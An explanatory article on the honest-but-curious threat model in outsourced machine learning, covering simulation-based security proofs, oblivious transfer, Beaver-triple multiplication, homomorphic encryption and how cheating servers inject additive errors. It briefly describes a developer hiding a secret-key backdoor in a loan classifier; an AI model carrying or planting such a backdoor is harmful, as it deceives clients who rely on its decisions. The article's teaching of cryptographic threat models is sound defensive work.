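# The honest-but-curious threat model in outsourced machine learning

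## Who hands what to whom when machine learning is outsourced?

Outsourced machine learning means paying another organisation to build or run a machine-learning model. That organisation often has to work with medical files, bank records or private messages, and cryptographers have devised several ways for it to do so without reading them. Most of these methods protect the data on the assumption that the organisation does the job exactly as agreed and only tries to learn more than it should, and they guarantee much less if it cheats. Cryptographers call this assumption the honest-but-curious threat model, where a threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and will do.

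In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, a program that uses an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve the loan. Suppose the bank gives the company its records of past loans, each marked with whether the borrower repaid, and the company returns a finished classifier. The bank is then the client, which supplies the data and uses the result, and the company is the developer, which trains the model.

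A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, usually called weights. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy methods for AI, writes it as f(x, θ), where x is the input (such as a loan applicant's details, turned into a list of numbers) and θ is the weights. A simple loan classifier has one weight for each detail. It multiplies each detail by its weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of repayment. A large language model is the same kind of function, with billions of weights.

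Training is the search for good weights, usually starting from random values. The training program compares the model's predictions with the known answers in the data, shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have improved the predictions, and repeats this many times. Inference comes after training, when the weights stay fixed and the model turns a new applicant's details into a decision.

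Goldwasser and colleagues give two reasons why the bank might outsource this work, which are that it lacks the computing power for training or the expertise to do it well. A bank that lacks only computing power can specify exactly what it wants done, but one that lacks expertise has to leave many of the choices to the company. Sharma and Chen (2020), in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms*, mention that some organisations also outsource because they want to learn from data spread over several owners.

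The practice is common in British finance. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms listed, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems rated "high materiality", roughly the ones that matter most to the business, the share was 53%. These figures presumably include ready-made products as well as models trained to order, so they overstate how many firms are in the bank's exact position.

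### What the client and the developer stand to lose

The obvious worry is privacy. The bank's records describe people who never agreed to show their finances to a technology company, and each new application adds another.

Sometimes the client also wants the model kept secret, because the bank would rather not have competitors or fraudsters study how it makes decisions. Often the developer wants secrecy because, as *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains, a model can embody a large investment in development and training, and a developer that sells access to a model does not want customers to obtain its weights.

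The last thing at stake is the correctness of the result, which is easy to confuse with accuracy. A classifier is accurate if it predicts repayment well, which the bank can check fairly easily by testing it on records it held back. The result is correct if the company ran the agreed training and delivered what came out. An accurate classifier can still be incorrect. Goldwasser and colleagues invented their bank example to show this. In their story, the company hides a backdoor in the classifier that lets someone with a secret key change a decision by slightly altering the application.

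### Four arrangements

How much the outsider gets to see depends on how the parties divide the work.

| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can read the model | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on readable data | The client and the developer | The developer, and the client on delivery | The client gets a finished model |
| A server runs a model on hidden inputs | Only the client | The server, or anyone if the weights are public | Only the client gets the answer |
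| Several servers train on data in pieces | Only the owners, each its own | Nobody, until enough servers combine their pieces | Whoever the owners choose gets the model |
| A central server combines updates from many data holders | Only the holders, each its own | The server and all the holders | The server and all the holders get the shared model |

**Training on readable data.** In the bank's deal as described so far, the company reads the loan records, trains the classifier and delivers it. By then it has seen every borrower's file and knows every weight, and it could keep copies of both. Sharma and Chen point out that a cloud customer has no verifiable way to stop the provider from looking at its data, so using a public cloud often means trusting the provider completely. The bank relies on paperwork instead of verification. In the British survey, Wraight reported, 81% of respondents relied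 on vendor assurances and contracts, and 24% claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

Trusted hardware can limit what the company sees. Some processors can create a sealed-off area, using technology such as Intel's SGX, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. The chip can also issue a signed statement of which program is running there. The bank could send its records into the sealed area to keep them from the company's staff, but it would then have to trust the chip's maker and design.

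**Running a model on hidden inputs.** Suppose the company has already trained a loan classifier and keeps it on its own server ("server" here means both the machine and whoever controls it). The bank wants a decision on one applicant without revealing who the applicant is. Cryptographers call this private inference. One method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The bank encrypts the input with its own key, and the server does its arithmetic on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the bank can decrypt.

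Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, did this with Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. The client holds the prompt (the model's input text) and the secret key, and the server holds the unencrypted weights. The server learns the prompt's length, but the words, the answer and every intermediate number that depends on them stay encrypted. On a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the server took 366.4 seconds to run a prompt of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) through the model, which takes a fraction of a second without encryption.

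Fan and colleagues did not try to protect that model's weights, because anyone can download them. A company with a proprietary classifier would want its weights protected too. *OptiPrime* (2026) combines homomorphic encryption with other techniques to keep the input private to the client and the weights private to the server. Both sides know the general layout of the network, and the client learns only the output.

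A server can also train on encrypted data. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a method in which the client encrypts the training set and then takes no further part. The bank could then hire computing power without showing anyone its loan records. In 2020, Sharma and Chen judged that the existing schemes of this kind required too much computation for real use, and considered private inference much simpler and more mature than private training.

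**Training on data in pieces.** The alternative to one server that cannot read the data is several servers that each hold a meaningless part of it. The technique for making the parts is secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them come together. An income of 40,000 might become 713,902 for one server and −673,902 for another. (Real systems draw the pieces from a fixed range of numbers that wraps round at the ends, so that one piece gives away nothing at all.)

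The servers compute with such pieces using secure multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties work out a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Each party is meant to learn only what it would have learned if someone they all trusted had collected the inputs, done the calculation in private and announced the answer. In *SecureML*, Mohassel and Zhang applied this to training. Data owners split their private data between two servers, which train the model together. Much later work uses the same arrangement, with two or more servers.

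Data owners may have little to do beyond supplying their data. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), medical institutions send pieces of their data to three dedicated servers and may then go offline. On a fast local network, the servers took about 1,200 seconds to train one model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. At a fifth of that network speed, training took about 2,700 seconds, because the servers have to exchange a great deal of data. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser, 2026) lists this dependence on the network as a drawback of secure multi-party computation, along with the need for separate hardware for each computing party. Homomorphic encryption requires only one server.

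The finished model is also split between the servers. They can send their pieces to the bank, which assembles the classifier, or keep them and process applications jointly. Either way, the data and model stay secret only if the servers don't pool what they hold, which cryptographers call collusion. If the two servers in Mohassel and Zhang's design colluded, they could read everything. The usual remedy is to choose servers whose owners have little reason to cooperate.

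**Combining updates from many data holders.** In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to many data holders. Each holder keeps its records, trains the model briefly on them, and returns an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the weights. The server merges the updates into a new model and begins another round. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* describes the motivation as training on decentralised datasets, with a server that only has to aggregate the updates. Ten banks could build a shared loan classifier this way without sending out any customer records.

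The banks in such a scheme are clients but also do part of the work, which changes who has to trust whom. A bank that trains on false records can damage the model for the other nine. The server never receives the data, but in the basic version it receives every update, which each bank computes from its customers' records. Sharma and Chen warn that such intermediate results may reveal information about the private data behind them.

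### The assumption about the outsider

Encryption and secret sharing hide information, but on their own they do not ensure that anyone does the computation correctly. *Cerium* (2025), which presents a system for encrypted inference on several graphics processors at once, states that homomorphic encryption provides confidentiality but does not guarantee a correct result, and it places servers that return wrong answers outside its threat model. Taubert and colleagues write that fully homomorphic schemes are not secure against active attacks, so even the privacy of the data depends on the server observing without interfering.

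The same holds for most private training. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, note that researchers very commonly design for a party that obeys the rules, because defending against one that breaks them takes more computation and communication. Most approaches in Sharma and Chen's survey also assume a cloud provider that may snoop but will do its share of the work and leave the data and the model intact. An honest-but-curious party, also called semi-honest or passive, follows the protocol (the agreed instructions for what each party computes, sends and returns) exactly but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. A malicious or active party may depart from the protocol in any way.

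## What exactly does honest-but-curious mean?

The honest-but-curious model dates from the 1980s, when cryptographers first showed that people can compute a joint result from private inputs without trusting anyone to collect them. Andrew Yao found a general method for two parties, and in 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published one for any number of parties. Hazay and Lindell (2010) explain in *Efficient Secure Two-Party Protocols* that the 1987 construction has two stages. The first produces a protocol that is secure if everyone follows it, and the second uses a general method to convert that protocol into one that also withstands cheating. Work on private machine learning often stops after the first stage.

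Defining "secure" is hard even when everyone follows the rules, because the result of a computation can itself reveal another party's input. In Heath's course exercises, *CS 598DH Secure Computation*, Alice and Bob add two private numbers, with the total wrapping round at some limit. Alice can subtract her own number from the total and get Bob's, and no protocol could prevent this. Requiring that no party learn anything about another's input is therefore too strict. A usable definition has to separate what a party learns from its result, which is allowed, from what it learns from the messages along the way.

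### The function, the view and the simulator

*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on such definitions, starts with the function that two parties want to compute. The first party has input x and the second has input y. The function f gives the first party f₁(x, y) and the second party f₂(x, y). In private inference, x could be the loan applicant's details, held by the bank, and y the company's weights. Then f₁(x, y) is the decision on the loan, and f₂(x, y) is empty because the company should learn nothing.

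A party's view is everything the protocol gives it to study, namely its own input, its random coins (the random values it draws while running the protocol) and all the messages it receives. The definition leaves out the party's output and the messages the party sends because the party can work these out from the rest.

Now suppose that an algorithm, given only the bank's input and output, can produce an imitation of the bank's view that nobody can tell from a real one. The bank could run this algorithm without exchanging any messages with the company. It could extract from the imitation anything it could extract from the real messages, so the real messages gave it no information beyond its output. Cryptographers call the algorithm a simulator, and they prove a protocol secure by writing one for each party.

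Real and simulated views are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm D that examines a view and outputs 1 or 0, the probability that D outputs 1 is almost the same for both. "Efficient" means that D's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, the security parameter (roughly, the length of the cryptographic keys). "Almost the same" means that the two probabilities differ by at most μ(n), where μ is a negligible function, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n³ is not.

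For a deterministic function, one that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, a protocol is secure against honest-but-curious parties if there are efficient simulators S₁ and S₂ such that

S₁(1ⁿ, x, f₁(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y, n)

S₂(1ⁿ, y, f₂(x, y)) ≈ view₂(x, y, n)

The left side of the first line is what S₁ produces from the first party's input x and output f₁(x, y). The right side is the first party's view when the two parties run the protocol on x and y with security parameter n. The second line is the same for the second party. The sign ≈ means computational indistinguishability, and 1ⁿ is a string of n ones that gives the simulator the value of n and enough time to work. Both lines must hold for all inputs x and y of equal length, and the same μ must work for all of them.

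The protocol must also be correct, which means that

Pr[output(x, y, n) ≠ f(x, y)] ≤ μ(n)

where output(x, y, n) is the pair of results that the parties end up with. This probability refers to runs in which both parties do as agreed. The condition therefore rules out badly designed protocols, but it gives no protection against a party that cheats.

### Functions that involve chance

Training is usually random because a network's starting weights are chosen at random, and the two lines above are too weak for random functions. Lindell gives an example in which two parties each hold a list of data. They want to merge the lists and each receive an independent random sample of the result, so that neither knows what the other received. If a faulty protocol gives both parties the same sample, each party's view still contains just one random sample, which a simulator can easily imitate from that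 party's output. Both views therefore pass the test, even though each party knows exactly what the other received.

The remedy is to test the view together with both parties' outputs:

(S₁(1ⁿ, x, f₁(x, y)), f(x, y)) ≈ (view₁(x, y, n), output(x, y, n))

with a matching line for the second party. On the left, f(x, y) is a single draw of both outputs, and the simulator receives the first party's half of that same draw. The faulty protocol now fails. In a real run, the sample in the first party's view always matches the second party's output, while on the left the two samples are independent and will usually differ, so D only has to compare them. Deterministic functions don't need this extra care because anyone who knows x and y can compute f(x, y), and adding it to both sides gives D nothing new to work with.

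### A complete proof: oblivious transfer

Lindell's first full proof is for oblivious transfer, a small task used as a building block in larger protocols. A sender holds two bits, b₀ and b₁, and a receiver obtains the one it chooses. The receiver must not learn the other bit, and the sender must not learn which one the receiver chose. Yao's method uses oblivious transfer to feed in input bits, and the Goldreich-Micali-Wigderson method uses it throughout the calculation.

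The protocol, which Shimon Even, Goldreich and Abraham Lempel published in 1985, relies on a trapdoor permutation, a function F that shuffles a huge set of values. Anyone can compute F(x) from x, but recovering x from F(x) is infeasible without a secret called the trapdoor. F comes with a function B that turns x into a single bit, and nobody who has only F(x) can guess B(x) correctly noticeably more than half the time. The symbol ⊕ combines two bits into 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, so combining a bit with the same second bit twice restores the original.

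Suppose the receiver wants b₁. (If it wants b₀, swap the subscripts.)

1. The sender generates F and its trapdoor, and sends the receiver a description of F without the trapdoor.
2. The receiver draws a random x₁ and computes y₁ = F(x₁). It draws y₀ directly at random, so it does not know the value x₀ for which F(x₀) = y₀. It sends y₀ and y₁.
3. The sender uses the trapdoor to recover x₀ and x₁. It sends β₀ = B(x₀) ⊕ b₀ and β₁ = B(x₁) ⊕ b₁.
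4. The receiver computes B(x₁) ⊕ β₁, which equals b₁.

The result is clearly correct, which leaves the two simulators.

The sender's view consists of its two bits, its coins, and the values y₀ and y₁ it receives. Its simulator is given the two bits but not which one the receiver wants. It draws coins for the sender, uses them to generate F as the real sender would, and then draws both y₀ and y₁ at random. In the real protocol, one of these values comes from applying F to a random value, but F only shuffles the set, so the result is also (almost exactly) random. The real and simulated views therefore look alike whichever bit the receiver wanted, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

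The receiver's view consists of its choice, its coins, the description of F, and then β₀ and β₁. The simulator is given the choice and b₁. It generates F itself, so it also has the trapdoor. It draws the receiver's coins, obtains x₁ and y₀ from them, and uses the trapdoor to find x₀. It can then compute β₁ = B(x₁) ⊕ b₁ correctly. It does not have b₀, so it sets β₀ = B(x₀), as if b₀ were 0.

If b₀ is 0, the imitation is perfect. If b₀ is 1, the real β₀ is the opposite bit, and the proof has to show that no efficient D can tell the difference. Suppose some D outputs 1 for 60% of simulated views and 50% of real ones. Someone could then use D to guess B(x₀) from F and the coins that produced y₀. They would make up the rest of the receiver's view, fill in a random bit as β₀ and run D. If D output 1, they would guess that B(x₀) was β₀, and otherwise they would guess the opposite bit.

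Half the time the random bit is B(x₀), so D receives a simulated view and the guess is right with probability 60%. The other half of the time D receives a real view, and the guess is right if D answers 0, which happens with probability 50%. Overall, the guess is right 55% of the time. In general, if D's answers differ by 1/p(n), the guesser succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2p(n)). This contradicts the assumption that nobody can guess B(x₀) noticeably better than chance, so no such D exists.

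The receiver's view includes the coins that produced y₀, so B(x₀) has to be hard to guess even for someone who has those coins. The proof therefore needs a permutation with this extra property, called an enhanced permutation.

A receiver that breaks the rules can easily get both bits. In step 2 it also draws x₀ and computes y₀ = F(x₀), which lets it unmask both β₀ and β₁. Lindell points out that the sender cannot detect this. As the proof shows, the sender cannot tell a value that came out of F from one drawn directly, and this keeps the receiver's choice private but also hides the cheating.

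### What the definition takes for granted

Heath (2025), in *Malicious Security*, describes honest-but-curious security as protection against one known program, the party's own part of the protocol. Security against a malicious party must hold for every efficient program the party might run instead.

The definition therefore assumes that the party uses its real input, so f(x, y) has a definite value that a proof can give to the simulator. In private inference, this means that the company runs the weights it actually holds. Those weights don't have to be good, because the definition takes each input as given. Similarly, a bank that trains on its own loan records is honest-but-curious even if the records are full of mistakes.

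The party also draws its random coins uniformly. Lindell warns that a party may be able to break a protocol completely by choosing its coins non-randomly, even if it follows the protocol in every other respect. Hazay and Lindell note that oblivious transfer is an example. Suppose the procedure for drawing y₀ reads the value directly off the coins. The receiver could pick x₀, compute F(x₀), use the result as its coins and run the rest of the agreed program exactly as written. It would then learn both bits. By the same standard, a developer that chooses a network's starting weights to hide a backdoor is not honest-but-curious, even if it runs every line of the agreed training code.

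The party may do almost anything with its view, including storing it indefinitely, comparing it with anything else it knows and running any efficient algorithm on it. The definition allows for outside knowledge by letting D have extra information too, including both parties' inputs. Even if the company already has a credit report on the applicant, a secure protocol adds nothing to what the company can work out.

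### When an honest party's word is enough

Some famous problems in cryptography become trivial when everyone is honest-but-curious. One is the zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover must convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Lindell observes that an honest-but-curious prover can simply say that the statement is correct. The other party can believe it, because the prover always follows the protocol, which allows it to say so only when the statement is true.

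A commitment scheme prevents a party from changing a value between choosing it and revealing it. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol, so it can just keep the value to itself and reveal it later. Similarly, if several such parties need a fair coin toss, one of them can toss a coin and tell the others the result.

A coin toss that looks more careful can still depend on both parties following the protocol. In one of Heath's examples, A and B each draw a random bit, A sends its bit to B, B replies with its own, and the result is the XOR of the two bits. This is secure if both parties are honest-but-curious. But B sees A's bit before replying, so a cheating B can send the same bit back and make the result 0 every time.

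Now suppose the loan company returns a classifier with a note saying that it ran the agreed program on all the bank's records, from random starting weights, for 20 epochs. If the company is honest-but-curious and the protocol requires a truthful report, the note is true and the bank has nothing to check. A cryptographer could add the note to a training protocol as a final message and prove the protocol secure in this model. But the proof would assume that the training took place, so it would give the bank no evidence that it did.

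Even in this model, honesty alone doesn't let the bank and the company compute a loan decision on private data, because the obvious honest method is to show each other the data. They can believe each other's claims about the computation, but they still need cryptography to keep their inputs hidden.

### Safe against cheats, unsafe against honest parties

Hazay and Lindell (2010) explain in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* that a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not always secure against honest-but-curious ones, even though honest-but-curious parties can do much less.

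In one of Heath's exercises, two parties hold one bit each. The second party should learn whether both bits are 1 (the logical AND), and the first should learn nothing. Suppose the first party is a company whose bit records whether a certain man is on its fraud list, and the second is a bank whose bit records whether he has applied for a loan. The bank should learn only whether both are true. In the crude protocol used here, the company sends its bit and the bank works out the AND.

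If the man has not applied, the bank's bit is 0, so its output is 0 whatever the company's bit is. A simulator given only these two zeros cannot reproduce the company's message, which might be 0 or 1. The protocol is therefore insecure against an honest-but-curious bank, which learns whether a man who never applied is on the fraud list.

However, the protocol counts as secure against a malicious bank. The definition for malicious parties compares the protocol with an ideal arrangement in which both sides send their bits to someone they trust, who returns the answer. A cheating bank could lie there too and send a 1. The AND of 1 and the company's bit is the company's bit, so the bank would learn it even in the ideal arrangement, and the protocol does no additional harm. A cheating company gains nothing either, because sending a false bit in the protocol has the same effect as sending it to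 the trusted person.

Security against malicious parties does not always imply security against honest-but-curious ones, because only the simulator for a malicious party may replace that party's input. Hazay and Lindell propose letting an honest-but-curious party change its input too, which makes the implication hold. *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* introduces a weaker version of the honest-but-curious model for the same purpose, and uses it to prove that certain protocols cannot exist in either of the usual models.

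This repair makes the theory tidier but weakens the security requirement. Under the revised definition, the AND protocol counts as secure against an honest-but-curious bank, even though the bank still learns about the man who never applied. Anyone who expects the parties to use their real inputs therefore needs a proof under the original definition, even if the protocol already has a proof of security against malicious parties.

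The problem arises only if the party could have learned at least as much from some other input as from its real one. In the AND example, entering 1 always reveals more than entering 0. Oblivious transfer has no such input, because a receiver that switches its choice gets the other bit and loses the one it wanted. *On the Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Secure Function Evaluation* (2012) confirms that for oblivious transfer, security against malicious parties does imply security against honest-but-curious ones.

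The definition of security against malicious parties has another gap when there are more than two parties. Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky point out in *MPC with Friends and Foes* that it limits what the malicious parties learn, but not what honest parties learn about one another. Suppose each secret is split into pieces held by different servers, any t + 1 pieces are enough to read it, and t of the servers are malicious. If the malicious servers send all their pieces to an honest server, it can add its own and read everyone's data, and the standard definition doesn't count this as a breach.

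Alon and colleagues propose a stricter definition that also requires a simulator for every group of up to h honest parties. They show that 2t + h must be less than m for m parties, up to t of them cheating, to compute every function under this definition and guarantee the honest parties their results. A general-purpose system would therefore need at least four servers to guard against one server that cheats and another that is honest but curious.

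### Which messages does a party get to read?

For more than two parties, the honest-but-curious definition has to allow for collusion. A proof needs a simulator for every group that might pool its views, and the simulator receives the inputs and outputs of the whole group. Smaller groups must be checked as well as the largest ones, even if they know less, as another of Heath's exercises shows. Suppose the first of three parties has a secret meant for the second, and a careless protocol also sends it to the third. The protocol passes the test for every pair, because any pair that includes the third party also includes someone entitled to the secret. It fails for the third party alone, which should never have received the secret.

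It also matters whether a party can read messages addressed to others. In *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*, Paverd, Martin and Brown define the honest-but-curious adversary as a legitimate participant that never departs from the protocol and tries to learn all it can from the messages it legitimately receives. Their example is an energy company that collects readings from smart meters. The adversary's view consists of what it knew at the start, the messages it received and whatever it can deduce from these by a fixed set of rules.

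The rules concern privacy questions, such as whether two messages came from the same household. If both contain a number that only one other participant knows, the company can conclude that this participant sent both. Paverd and colleagues treat encryption as perfect and leave out probability, so a fact is either deducible or not. This is cruder than Lindell's definition, but a computer can check it automatically. They added the rules to an existing program for analysing protocols and found both known and new attacks.

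They contrast the honest-but-curious participant with the Dolev-Yao attacker, a standard model of an enemy who controls the network and can forge messages. Even a passive Dolev-Yao attacker, who only listens, can monitor every channel, whereas an honest-but-curious party reads only the messages others send to it.

This makes little difference in a two-party protocol, since each party has sent or received every message, but it matters a great deal when a client splits its data between servers. A server that eavesdrops on the other's connection can add the two pieces of an applicant's income and recover the figure. Such protocols therefore need private channels, which ordinary public-key encryption can provide, as Hazay and Lindell note.

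Encrypted channels can still reveal where a message came from. Paverd and colleagues caution that a real system may attach identifying details, such as an IP address, that the protocol's description leaves out. A server that records these details is still following the protocol, but a proof based on that description does not cover what the server learns from them.

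## Where do private learning protocols rely on parties following the rules?

Suppose the bank wants a decision on an applicant but won't show the company the applicant's details, and the company won't show the bank its classifier's weights. As in Mohassel and Zhang's design, each splits its data between the same two servers, which then have to run a neural network on numbers that neither server can read.

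Each layer of a neural network repeats a short calculation many times. The layer multiplies some inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function called the activation. Each of the two servers does part of every step and relies on the other to do the rest correctly.

### One multiplication in pieces

In this example, arithmetic wraps round at 32, so 35 becomes 3 and −4 becomes 28. (Real systems wrap round at a much larger power of two and scale fractions up to whole numbers.) One of the applicant's details is x = 3, which the bank has split into 20 and 15. The matching weight is w = 5, which the company has split into 9 and 28.

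Adding shared numbers is easy because each server adds the pieces it holds. Multiplying by a number that both servers know is also easy. If the weight were public, server 1 would compute 5 × 20 = 4 and server 2 would compute 5 × 15 = 11, which are pieces of 15. But the company wants to keep its weights secret. The full product, (20 + 15) × (9 + 28), includes 20 × 28 and 15 × 9, and each server holds only one factor of each.

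The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which Donald Beaver proposed in 1991. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The servers hold all three in pieces before the applicant's data arrives. Here a = 7, b = 4 and c = 28.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Total, modulo 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| w | 9 | 28 | 5 |
| a | 12 | 27 | 7 |
| b | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| c | 11 | 17 | 28 |
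| x − a | 8 | 20 | 28, or −4 |
| w − b | 11 | 22 | 1 |
| xw | 27 | 20 | 15 |

Each server subtracts its piece of a from its piece of x, and its piece of b from its piece of w, and sends the results to the other. Both servers can now add the pieces and find that x − a = −4 and w − b = 1. Cryptographers call this opening the values. The product then follows from a formula that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, use in a system for running models on long private documents:

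xw = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b)

With the numbers above, this is 28 − 16 + 7 − 4 = 15. (The formula comes from writing x as (x − a) + a and w as (w − b) + b, then multiplying out.) Neither server knows a, b or c, so each puts its own pieces of them into the formula. Server 2 gets 17 − 24 + 27 = 20. Server 1 does the same but also adds the last term, −4, which both servers know, and gets 11 − 120 + 12 − 4 = −101, which wraps round to 27. The pieces 27 and 20 add up to 47, which wraps round to 15.

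The opened values reveal nothing because a and b act as masks. Since a is equally likely to be any of the 32 numbers, so is x − a, whatever x is. For instance, server 1 received 20 from server 2. If x were 10, server 2's piece of x would be 22, and with 2 as its piece of a, it would still have sent 20. Every other value of x is equally consistent with that message. A simulator for server 1 can therefore draw the message at random, as the honest-but-curious definition requires.

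However, a mask can safely be used only once. In *FuseFSS*, a system for running language models on two servers, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out that if two secrets share a mask, the difference between the opened values equals the difference between the secrets. If the applicant's next detail were 10 and the servers masked it with 7 again, they would open 3. Both servers could then subtract −4 from 3 and learn that the second detail is 7 higher than the first.

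### Where the triple comes from

The simplest source is a dealer. In *STR* (2020), a third party draws a and b, computes c = ab, splits all three and sends each server its pieces, and then has no further role. But the servers must trust the dealer to multiply correctly, and the bank must trust it to keep the numbers secret. Anyone who knows that a = 7 and sees the opened value x − a = −4 can work out that x = 3.

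The servers can also make the triple themselves. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets its triples from oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two values without revealing its choice. Suppose the servers have drawn the pieces of a and b shown in the table. The product c equals (12 + 27) × (30 + 6). Server 1 can compute 12 × 30 alone, and server 2 can compute 27 × 6, but 12 × 6 requires a number from each server.

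In one standard method, the servers go through server 2's number one binary digit at a time, where 6 is 4 + 2. For each digit, server 1 draws a new random number r and offers two numbers, r and r plus 12 times what the digit is worth. These transfers carry whole numbers instead of single bits. Server 2 takes the second number for the digits worth 4 and 2, and r for the others. The numbers it receives add up to 12 × 6 plus all the random numbers. Server 1 keeps the negative of the sum of the random numbers as its piece. They repeat the procedure for 27 × 30.

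If server 1 puts a wrong number into its offers, the servers end up with a triple in which c is not ab. Any error in c then carries straight over into the product. With c = 2 instead of 28, the formula gives 21 instead of 15. Zhu and colleagues therefore list valid triples among the assumptions in the proof for their system.

### Additive error

A server can produce the same wrong answer even when the triple is correct. Suppose server 1 adds 6 to its piece of the product, changing it from 27 to 1. The pieces 1 and 20 now add up to 21. Server 2 can't detect the change, because its own piece is still 20 and server 1's piece could be any number from 0 to 31.

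In an additive error, a deviating party secretly adds a constant to the result of a shared multiplication. Jagielski and colleagues write the result as x·y + ε, and stress that the cheating party has to choose ε without knowing x or y. For example, if Server 1 adds 6 to a product of 15, it knows that the result is 6 too high, but not that it went from 15 to 21. According to Jagielski and colleagues, nearly all protocols designed for honest-but-curious parties allow additive errors, and some allow no other kind of cheating. Their attacks on training use only additive errors.

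Server 1 could also lie a step earlier, when the servers open x − a. If it sends 10 instead of 8, both servers will work with −2 instead of −4, and the formula gives 28 − 8 + 7 − 2 = 25. This is 5 × 5, the product they would have found if the applicant's detail had been 5, so the false message has the same effect as adding 2 to the input.

In some systems, three servers hold overlapping pieces, so a server that changes its pieces may produce a mismatch. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses this to catch additive errors when three servers add up clients' updates. Each server rebuilds the new model and sends the others a short fingerprint of it, and the fingerprints differ if someone tampered. Overlap gives much less protection during multiplications, because an error that a server adds then becomes part of the new pieces, which still match when the servers check them.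 Jagielski and colleagues aimed their attacks mainly at systems with this kind of overlap.

Designers of private learning protocols often leave tampering with results out of their threat models. For example, *LRD-MPC* (2026), which speeds up inference on shared data, states that honest-but-curious adversaries will not modify the final results.

### Comparison and activation

To finish the calculation for one neuron (one unit of the layer), the servers add the bias. Suppose the bias is −20, which the company has split into 5 and 7. Server 1 adds 5 to 27 and gets 0, and server 2 adds 7 to 20 and gets 27. The total is 27, which stands for −5 because these systems treat the upper half of the range as negative numbers.

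The most common activation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The neuron should therefore output 0. With server 1's extra 6, the total and the output would both have been 1.

The servers first have to find out whether the total is negative, which neither can tell from its own piece. They can do this by feeding the binary digits of both pieces into a circuit of logic gates that adds them and outputs the sign. Each AND gate is a small multiplication and uses up a small triple. Jagielski and colleagues observe that an error in the last AND gate is enough to reverse the answer.

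Function secret sharing, the method that Ma and colleagues build on, needs fewer messages. In an example where the total z is 27 and arithmetic is modulo 32, a dealer draws a random mask of 10 and the servers open z + 10, which is 5. If z were non-negative (0 to 15), the opened value would be between 10 and 25, so z is negative. The servers must not see the limits 10 and 25, because these would reveal the mask and therefore z, so the dealer hides the test inside two keys, one for each server. Each server applies its key to the public number 5 and gets a bit that looks random. The XOR of the two bits shows whether z is negative.

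Here the answer is 0, meaning the value is negative, so the servers might hold 1 and 1. If server 1 flips its bit, the answer becomes 1. As with additive error, the server can reverse the result without knowing what it was.

ReLU is this bit times z. The servers hold two bits, b₁ and b₂, whose XOR is the bit, and they must convert it into shares that add up to it before they can multiply it by z. The XOR equals b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂, so the conversion takes one multiplication, and multiplying the result by z takes another. A server can add an error to either. If server 1 flipped its bit in the comparison, the neuron outputs −5 instead of 0. In general, a flipped comparison makes ReLU output negative totals unchanged and replace positive ones with 0.

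After the last layer, each server sends the bank its piece of the result, which looks like a random number. The bank adds the two pieces to get a score, but it has nothing to compare the score to.

### When only the client holds the key

Homomorphic encryption doesn't need the second server, because the company can compute on encrypted details that only the bank can decrypt. The company's server multiplies them by its unencrypted weights and adds the encrypted products.

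According to *Cerium*, the scheme most often used for this, CKKS, can only add, multiply and shift the positions of encrypted numbers, so the server must approximate ReLU and similar functions with polynomials. Many systems avoid this by combining encryption with secret sharing. In *SecMoE*, the client encrypts its data, and the server multiplies it by the weights and subtracts a random mask before returning the result. With x = 3, w = 5 and a mask of 20, the client decrypts 15 − 20 = 27 (mod 32), and the server keeps the 20. These two numbers are secret shares of 15, so the client and the server can compute the activation together, much as two servers would.

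Zhu and colleagues use a similar combination. Their system took 77.3 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor to run a 12-layer model on a 2,048-token document.

Shen and colleagues assume that both client and server are honest-but-curious, and so does *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running language models on encrypted prompts.

The client can't check that the server follows the protocol, because an encrypted number doesn't show how it was produced. The company could multiply by 7 instead of 5, or run a smaller and cheaper model. It could also ignore the bank's data and encrypt any score it likes, since encrypting requires only the public key. In each case, the bank receives a result that decrypts to a plausible number.

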